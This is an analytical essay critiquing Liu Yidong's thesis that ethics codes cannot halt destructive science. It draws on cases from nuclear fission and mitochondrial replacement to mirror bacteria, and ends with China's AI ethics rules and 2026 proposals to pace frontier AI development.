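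Liu argues that Hahn's research must have been responsible, or Hahn would not have won a Nobel Prize. This is a poor argument, and Liu undermines it elsewhere in the article when he complains that scientists can win great prizes for discoveries whose applications bring disaster. But his point does not depend on the prize, because Hahn's conduct was ordinary good science by any standard available in 1938, and it still produced destructive knowledge.

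The history fits the forbidden-zone dilemma less well. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone knew of an element that could sustain one. He saw that it might lead to bombs, and he assigned a patent on the idea to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. So at least one person recognised the danger before the neighbouring knowledge existed. But Szilard could not persuade everyone else. In early 1939 he asked physicists in the United States and France to withhold their results on the neutrons that fission releases. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and the Americans soon followed. As Liu would predict, one group's refusal was enough to end the attempt at secrecy.

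A second attempt at secrecy went better. From 1940, American physicists held back papers on fission, including a measurement showing that very pure graphite could help sustain a chain reaction. German physicists had tested impure graphite and judged it unsuitable, and their project came to rely on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this contributed to the German failure. Secrecy among the scientists of one country at least did not make matters worse, and it may have gained time when it mattered most.

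The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, is Liu's best example of how what counts as "responsible" depends on one's standpoint. Albert Einstein signed a letter urging President Roosevelt to support work on uranium because he feared that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first. Liu says the project was responsible innovation from that standpoint, but that nothing could be less responsible from the standpoint of humanity. Later events strengthen his point. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany had no serious bomb programme, so the original reason for the work had gone. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the project, but almost all of his colleagues stayed.

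### The child conceived for a birth abroad

Liu's modern example is a baby born in 2016. He writes that the United States had banned a gene-editing technique for making "three-parent" babies, so an American team used it in Mexico, which did not restrict it. The technique is actually mitochondrial replacement, which does not involve gene editing. Mitochondria supply a cell with energy and carry a few dozen genes of their own, which a child inherits from its mother. If those genes are faulty, a doctor can move the nuclear DNA from the mother's egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria.

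John Zhang of a fertility clinic in New York led the team. The mother carried a mutation that causes Leigh syndrome, a severe disease of the nervous system, and had lost two children to it. Congress had barred the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering applications to create a pregnancy with such an embryo. Zhang's group did the work on the egg in New York and had the embryo transferred to the mother's womb in Mexico. The case clearly shows scientists crossing a border to avoid a rule. In 2017 the FDA told Zhang to stop marketing the technique. Clinics in Ukraine and Greece later offered similar procedures for infertility.

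The case is much weaker evidence about catastrophe. A botched procedure would have been a tragedy for one family, but the harm could not have spread to anyone else. The child was a boy, and men rarely if ever pass on their mitochondria, so even his descendants were at little risk. A country that tolerates an experimental fertility treatment might still act against someone trying to make a more contagious virus.

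In Britain, by contrast, Parliament legalised the same technology in 2015, and in 2017 the fertility regulator licensed a clinic in Newcastle to use it, with separate approval required for each patient. In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that eight children had been born to seven women at high risk of passing on mitochondrial disease. All eight were healthy at birth. The faulty mitochondrial DNA was either undetectable in their blood or present at levels of up to 16 percent, below those that usually cause disease. The doctors are still following the children, whereas the parents of the boy born in 2016 declined further tests of his mitochondria unless they were medically necessary.

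The British rules could not have prevented what happened in Mexico, but they gave patients a legal alternative and produced far better evidence about safety than one birth abroad could. Part of regulation's value lies in what it does for people who stay within the rules, whereas Liu presents it as a barrier that others can get around.

Liu could have chosen a more damaging case. The news site Huanqiu (2019), in *科学研究怎样守好伦理之门* ("How scientific research can guard the gate of ethics"), recalls that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in November 2018 that twin girls had been born after he edited their genes as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. This experiment did involve gene editing, and He Jiankui carried it out in China, against Chinese guidelines. A court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019. The sentence may deter others, but it came a year after the births.

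### Mirror bacteria

The best case against Liu began in December 2024, when 38 scientists published a warning in the journal *Science* about mirror bacteria. The molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves. Living things build proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA with right-handed sugars, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by molecular shape, so they might fail to detect such an organism, and the viruses and other predators that keep bacteria in check might leave it alone. The scientists feared lethal infections in people, animals and plants worldwide. They asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for the work, unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe.

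According to the forbidden-zone dilemma, this should not happen. The scientists recognised the danger while most of the necessary techniques were still missing, and they thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. Some of them had a professional interest in going ahead, including Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, who had been working towards a mirror cell and gave the project up. In June 2025 scientists and policymakers discussed the risks at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, the first of several international meetings that year.

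The case supports other parts of Liu's argument better. Mirror-image molecules may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and some chemists who work on them worry that restrictions aimed at whole mirror cells will spread to their research. They are arguing about the size of the forbidden zone, as Liu would expect. The call also had not become binding. When the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* set its Doomsday Clock in January 2026, it noted that the international community still had no plan for dealing with the risk.

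The absence of any known mirror bacterium is almost no evidence that the call has worked, because nobody can make one yet. The real test will come when many laboratories can carry out the remaining steps. For now, only a few groups have the necessary skills, and some of their leaders signed the warning. The case is therefore currently near the bottom right of the table above, where a voluntary norm can be very effective.

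### Artificial intelligence

Wang Yanyu (2020) applied Liu's thesis to AI in *人工智能风险研究* ("Research on AI risk"). Wang works at Liu's institute and published in the same journal issue, with support from the same research project, so the paper is not an outside check on the thesis. Wang quotes Liu on the failure of ethics and argues that AI shows the same pattern: ethical rules are not binding, companies do not regulate themselves, terrorists can easily copy software, and researchers recognise no forbidden zones.

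Wang's strongest evidence is on autonomous weapons, where scientists largely agreed among themselves but the states that develop the weapons ignored them. In July 2018, about 2,400 researchers and developers from more than 90 countries signed a declaration against lethal autonomous weapons. Two months later, at a UN meeting in Geneva, Russia, the United States, South Korea, Israel and Australia opposed formal negotiations on such weapons, and the meeting produced only non-binding recommendations.

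The example of Google is more mixed. In 2018 employees protested against Project Maven, an American military programme for analysing images with AI, and the company decided to leave it. Wang asks whether Google would stay away from such work for long, and points out that Amazon and Microsoft were keen to supply the military. The doubt was justified, since Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025. Staff pressure changed what one company did for several years but did not stop the work. Wang also lists AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, as an uncontrollable technology that the company built despite having an ethics board. It is hard to see how this example shows a failure of ethics, because AlphaGo harmed nobody.

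Wang reports that Liu also claims AI could endanger humanity well before it surpasses human intelligence in general, because AI can itself produce destructive knowledge. When Liu returned to the subject in 2024, he said the weak response to the surge in AI confirmed that the world's defences are full of gaps. In a 2026 warning, AI scientists agreed with him in part.

In April 2026 leading AI scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell, met at the Royal Society in London and signed a joint statement. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (清华大学智能产业研究院) published it in full in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The scientists expected that within a year, individuals and groups with very few resources would gain some of the cyberattack abilities that only states had possessed. They called existing safeguards far from adequate and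 thought some damage was now likely. They wanted governments and developers to set the thresholds for testing and delaying powerful models through "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone".

Like Liu, the scientists describe dangerous ability spreading to people whom no ethics code reaches, and defences that lag behind it. But they also thought urgent action could keep the damage from reaching the scale of a whole society. Several of their proposals, such as giving defenders early access to new models and making the screening of DNA orders mandatory, do not rely on anyone's good character. Their forecast about cyberattacks is an expert judgment, and the year it covers runs until April 2027.

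Early access for defenders can help because people can fix a software flaw, whereas they cannot change the physics of a fission bomb. Knowledge of a flaw loses most of its value to an attacker once people install a patch. Liu is right that a discovery need be made only once, but a patch also needs to be written only once, although every site then has to install it. Early access can reduce the risk but cannot remove it, because a criminal who finds a flaw first has no reason to report it.

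The proposal to delay some releases is an attempt to escape the Collingridge dilemma. The scientists point out that once developers release an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, they cannot take it back. A delay would give people time to test the model and repair the systems it might attack while control is still possible. It would help only if rival developers observed it too, so Liu's point about defectors applies here as well. But few companies can build the most advanced models, so a compact on delays would have to bind far fewer parties than a rule for every laboratory in the world.

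## The remedies: compulsory ethics and a different economy

Liu thinks competition rewards people for ignoring ethics codes, so he proposes "hard ethics" (科技硬伦理), a compulsory worldwide system of licences and bans for dangerous research. He also wants to change the rewards, through an economy that depends less on risky technology and pays people well for keeping humanity safe.

### The township factory

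In 2015, Liu compared the United States to a polluting paper mill run as a township enterprise (乡镇企业), one of the small rural factories that spread across China in the 1980s. He thinks such a mill could not earn as much if it had to meet environmental standards, and that the United States likewise innovates so quickly because it saves on precautions.

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and the usual remedy is to make whoever causes the harm pay for it. This remedy works badly for catastrophes, which supports Liu. Suppose a company worth 10 billion dollars starts a project with a one in 1,000 chance of causing 10 trillion dollars of damage. The expected damage is 10 billion dollars. But a court could take no more than the company is worth, so the company's expected loss is only 10 million dollars. If the project earned 20 million dollars, the owners would gain from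 it, even though the expected damage is 500 times that amount.

Profit does not explain weapons programmes, and in 2020 Liu added "extensive competition", in which rivals sacrifice both safety and the environment. He warns of a "competition-mode trap" (竞争方式陷阱), in which countries think only about beating each other and overlook the danger in how they compete. For example, a country that starts a nuclear war may do itself more harm than its rival could have done by winning.

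### Whether the model is Western

Liu blames the market system that the West has built since the Industrial Revolution. Yet in 2015 he wrote that all innovation today is extensive, and that developing countries were also investing more in high technology despite the warnings. The Soviet Union had no market economy, but it built the largest nuclear arsenal in history and a huge secret biological weapons programme.

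China's own technology race also doesn't fit the label "Western". Its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and seven other government bodies set out a national drive to bring AI into factories in *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). In July 2026 the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization offered up to 20 million yuan for core technologies such as AI coding models and industrial agents, and up to 10 million yuan for safety and security products for industrial models and agents. These offers appear in *上海市进一步推动“AI+制造”发展的若干措施* (2026) ("Measures to further promote 'AI + manufacturing' in Shanghai"). Shanghai is certainly racing, but it is also funding work on the risks rather than simply leaving them to others.

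Some of Liu's Chinese colleagues see a broader cause. Wang and Gao trace the underlying attitude to nature to the West, but add that China's rapid rise has changed the balance of power and led countries to speed up research. Liu quotes Liu Xiaoting's remark that the fatal flaw lies in a whole global civilisation based on competition. This explanation fits the Soviet and Chinese cases better, but it makes the problem harder to solve. Liu ends his 2020 article by saying that China's peaceful rise offers new hope for human security, but if rivalry itself is the cause, another strong competitor could just as easily make matters worse. In the abstract of his 2024 paper, Liu also calls for building a "world science centre" faster, a term that usually means the world's leading country in science.

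### Think tanks, culture and rewards for safety

Liu's "intelligence industry revolution" would centre the economy on think tanks, cultural and creative businesses, and social enterprises, which trade for a social purpose. He pairs it with a scientific revolution, in which social science and interdisciplinary research play a larger role, and a technological revolution based on innovations that people can control.

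Liu does not explain in his 2020 article why these industries would displace dangerous ones. One possible reason, based on his 2015 argument, is that films, designs and advice could give companies new things to sell without new physics or biology. But he also thinks that only research and development produces novelty reliably, so he would have to show that culture can do this too.

Even a booming cultural sector would not necessarily mean less dangerous technology. Demand for better video games paid for much of the development of graphics processors, which AI researchers then used to train neural networks. Selling more films would not reduce a government's demand for weapons. Think tanks are not always a safe alternative either, since analysts at the American RAND Corporation worked out much of the theory of nuclear war.

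The plan to reward safety work has a clearer mechanism. Liu argues that good ideas rarely defeat vested interests, such as the arms industry, and that change depends on the emergence of a group that benefits from it. He therefore wants people who serve society's long-term needs and human security to earn far more than they do now. High pay would attract talented people, who would become a lobby for the public interest. Liu calls this a revolution in the distribution of wealth. He thinks that if markets really paid people according to their contribution, nobody would have a fortune of billions.

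Liu does not say who would pay or how much. Success is also hard to measure, because a prevented disaster looks the same as one that was never going to happen. Experts who earn more when they find more danger have a reason to exaggerate. Rewards work best where buyers can check the result. Software companies already pay outsiders who report security flaws, and the US government's Project BioShield paid for vaccines and drugs. But such payments do not reduce the profits from risky work, so they would have to be very large, or governments would also have to tax or restrict that work.

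### What hard ethics requires

Hard ethics would supply those restrictions. Liu gives it five parts:

- Some research is forbidden. Anyone who breaks the rules may never again work in that field or publish research results.
- Scientists in high-risk fields, such as synthetic biology, gene editing and "strong" AI, need a licence from a national or international authority and lose it if they break the rules.
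- Every text, photograph or video of high-risk results carries a tracing code to show that its author has a licence. Inspectors, with help from AI, delete anything without a valid code.
- The United Nations and other international bodies create uniform laws and ethical rules for the whole world.
- Values become part of science itself. Liu describes present science as a flat plane of phenomena and analysis, and he wants values as a third dimension, so that ethics and law guide research from within.

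These parts rest on Liu's view that the decision to develop a technology should depend on whether people can control its harms, whatever its benefits. This rule is much stricter than ordinary regulation, which weighs harms against benefits.

The licence is the most practical part. The US select agent programme already vets the people who handle dangerous germs, so a government can run such a system. But it is expensive. Dias and colleagues found in 2010 that after the United States tightened these rules, research on anthrax and Ebola produced between a fifth and half as many papers per dollar as before.

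The forbidden areas conflict with Liu's own forbidden-zone dilemma, according to which nobody can recognise dangerous research early enough to ban it. Licensing a whole field partly avoids this problem, because the authority does not need to know in advance which experiment will go wrong. But the authority then has to supervise much harmless work, and a licensed scientist can still make a dangerous discovery by accident, as Otto Hahn did with fission.

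### The cost to open science

The tracing codes would do the most damage to open science. Liu himself says a laboratory can lock up a virus but not the knowledge of how to make it. Deleting a paper after people have copied it does not remove that knowledge, though it might keep casual searchers from finding it. Deletion would therefore have to happen almost at once, which would leave little time to judge difficult cases.

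A dispute over bird flu research shows how difficult such reviews can be. In December 2011 a US advisory board recommended that two teams leave details out of papers on how they had made the H5N1 virus spread between ferrets. In March 2012, after seeing revised versions, the board supported full publication. It took months to review two papers and changed its mind, while Liu's inspectors would have to review every paper in several large fields.

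Whoever issues the codes could also suppress information that people urgently need. In January 2020 Chinese health authorities told laboratories not to publish results on the new coronavirus without permission. Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, nevertheless let a colleague post its genome online on 11 January, and vaccine developers started work within days. The authorities closed his laboratory for "rectification" the next day. Under a tracing system, they could have refused to issue a code for the genome and had it deleted everywhere.

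Unlicensed scientists might also be unable to publish a detailed warning about a licensed colleague's experiment. Liu supports openness in other contexts, and in another 2020 paper he argued that open evaluation would set off an "open science revolution". He could reduce the conflict with a much smaller system than the one he proposes, requiring codes only for detailed methods in a few areas and letting anyone publish criticism.

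### Getting every country to agree

The main objection to hard ethics is that it requires international agreement, which Liu says the world lacks. If scientists can escape ethics rules by crossing a border, they can also escape a licensing system by moving to a country that stays out of it. In Liu's account of the bullet-train dilemma, the world has not even agreed on the diagnosis, and he cites Brexit and American withdrawals from international bodies as signs that countries are moving apart.

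Getting countries to sign a treaty would not be enough either. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system, and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Inspectors have had more success with nuclear material because they can measure and count it, which would be much harder to do with what biologists know.

Liu replies that the danger is too urgent to wait for consensus. He quotes Max Planck's observation that a new scientific truth gains acceptance when its opponents die, and says there is no time for that. He wants institutions that decide within fixed time limits and without general agreement. He criticises constructive technology assessment, in which social scientists help shape a technology from the start, because there are too few trained people to cover every dangerous technology in time.

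Liu also has a theory of when leaders act, the "face-or-avoid" model (直面-回避). A leader can gain by avoiding a slow-moving problem, because others or later generations will suffer the consequences. But when events move fast, the consequences arrive before the leader can pass them on, so facing the problem is in the leader's own interest. Liu wrote this during the Covid-19 pandemic, which he treats as a fast-moving problem. He thinks technology now moves so fast that everyone alive will share the consequences, including the rich, who cannot buy their way out as they can with pollution.

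The model does not separate how fast a technology changes from how soon a disaster is likely. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 1 percent a year, which would be terrible. A leader who stays in office for five years has about a 95 percent chance of leaving before it happens, but bears the burden of restrictions immediately. That leader has a selfish reason to avoid the problem, however fast the technology is changing. Some leaders were slow to act even in the pandemic, when the consequences arrived within weeks.

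Time limits can make a government act faster, but they don't bind other governments. The closest precedent for a worldwide rule without worldwide consent is Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council adopted in 2004. It requires every country to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. The Council's 15 members bound the rest of the world, so Liu's idea is not impossible. But each country writes and enforces its own laws, and many have done so incompletely. Any of the five permanent members could also have vetoed the resolution. The permanent members supported a rule against terrorists, but hard ethics would restrict their own laboratories.

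### China's ethics rules

China has built a compulsory domestic system of ethics review. The central authorities issued general opinions on technology ethics in March 2022 and trial rules for ethics review in 2023. Under the 2023 rules, institutions review their own projects, and outside experts also check projects on a high-risk list, which includes creating new species that could greatly affect human health or the environment.

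A third set of rules covers AI. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that ten government departments announced it on 3 April 2026. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, universities, companies and other institutions that work on AI must set up ethics committees. These normally decide on a project within 30 days and can suspend or end it if its risks change. In emergencies they generally have 72 hours to decide, so China already uses the kind of time limit that Liu wants.

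The rules are much milder than hard ethics. Committees approve projects instead of licensing people, and they consider whether a project's risks are reasonable given its benefits, a trade-off that Liu rejects for dangerous technology. The rules contain no lifelong bans and apply only inside China. A researcher's own institution usually makes the first decision, although it may profit from the work.

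China Electronics News lists three kinds of AI work that outside experts must review: systems joining humans and machines that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; systems that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes; and highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk. None of these clearly covers a model that explains how to make a pathogen or finds flaws in software, which would be closest to destructive knowledge. An earlier draft had a similar emphasis. Its reviews were meant to confirm that technology did not endanger lives or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party, CSET says in its translation, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*.

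It is too early to know how well the system works. The industry ministry began a pilot programme in May 2026, at first only in regions with national AI pilot zones (Xinhua, *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services*, 2026).

Many Chinese scholars expect better governance to succeed. Li Zhengfeng and Liu Yaoyao (2024), in *科技伦理治理要准确把握新科技革命及其伦理问题的新特点* ("Technology ethics governance must grasp the new features of the technological revolution"), agree with Liu Yidong that ethical problems now arise during basic research and are hard to predict. They recommend constantly updating risk assessments, putting experts from several disciplines on review committees, and teaching ethics to students and the public. These measures are a sensible response to uncertainty, but they do not address laboratories that avoid review.

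Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University in Shanghai come closer to Liu's diagnosis. In *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, they accept that ethical principles are not legally binding, and think that even turning them into laws and technical standards will not be enough for artificial superintelligence. They propose "intelligent contracts" between people and machines, with software called "Ethicist AI" that monitors for ethical conflicts, suspends them and leaves the decision to humans. This might restrain a machine whose developer installs the software, but a reckless developer could leave it out.

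### Slowing down AI

People at the leading AI companies have described a problem much like Liu's. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees said competition puts every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned of a commercial "race to the bottom".

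In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators with employee-like access, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced work. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for its own AI research. These rules would be much easier to enforce than hard ethics because they would bind only a few large companies.

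Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei says the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy. He calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

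The six-week delay may do little to slow the field. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This fits Liu's view that one competitor's restraint achieves little while the others continue. But the forecast measures only postponement, and the delay could still reduce the risk if Anthropic uses the time to make its model harder to steal.

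Waiting before each new model would do more. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted would delay it by 37. The delay is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two. All these figures depend on uncertain assumptions about how fast AI can speed up its own development.

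The AI Futures Project wants a far longer slowdown. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so the two countries would probably have to cooperate. The group wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by negotiations. In July it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

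Such negotiations would be hard. China called the September proposals a "Cold War tactic", as TechRadar reported in *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Amodei gives Chinese leaders some reason for suspicion by saying that democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first. China is unlikely to accept a slowdown that it believes would keep it in second place.
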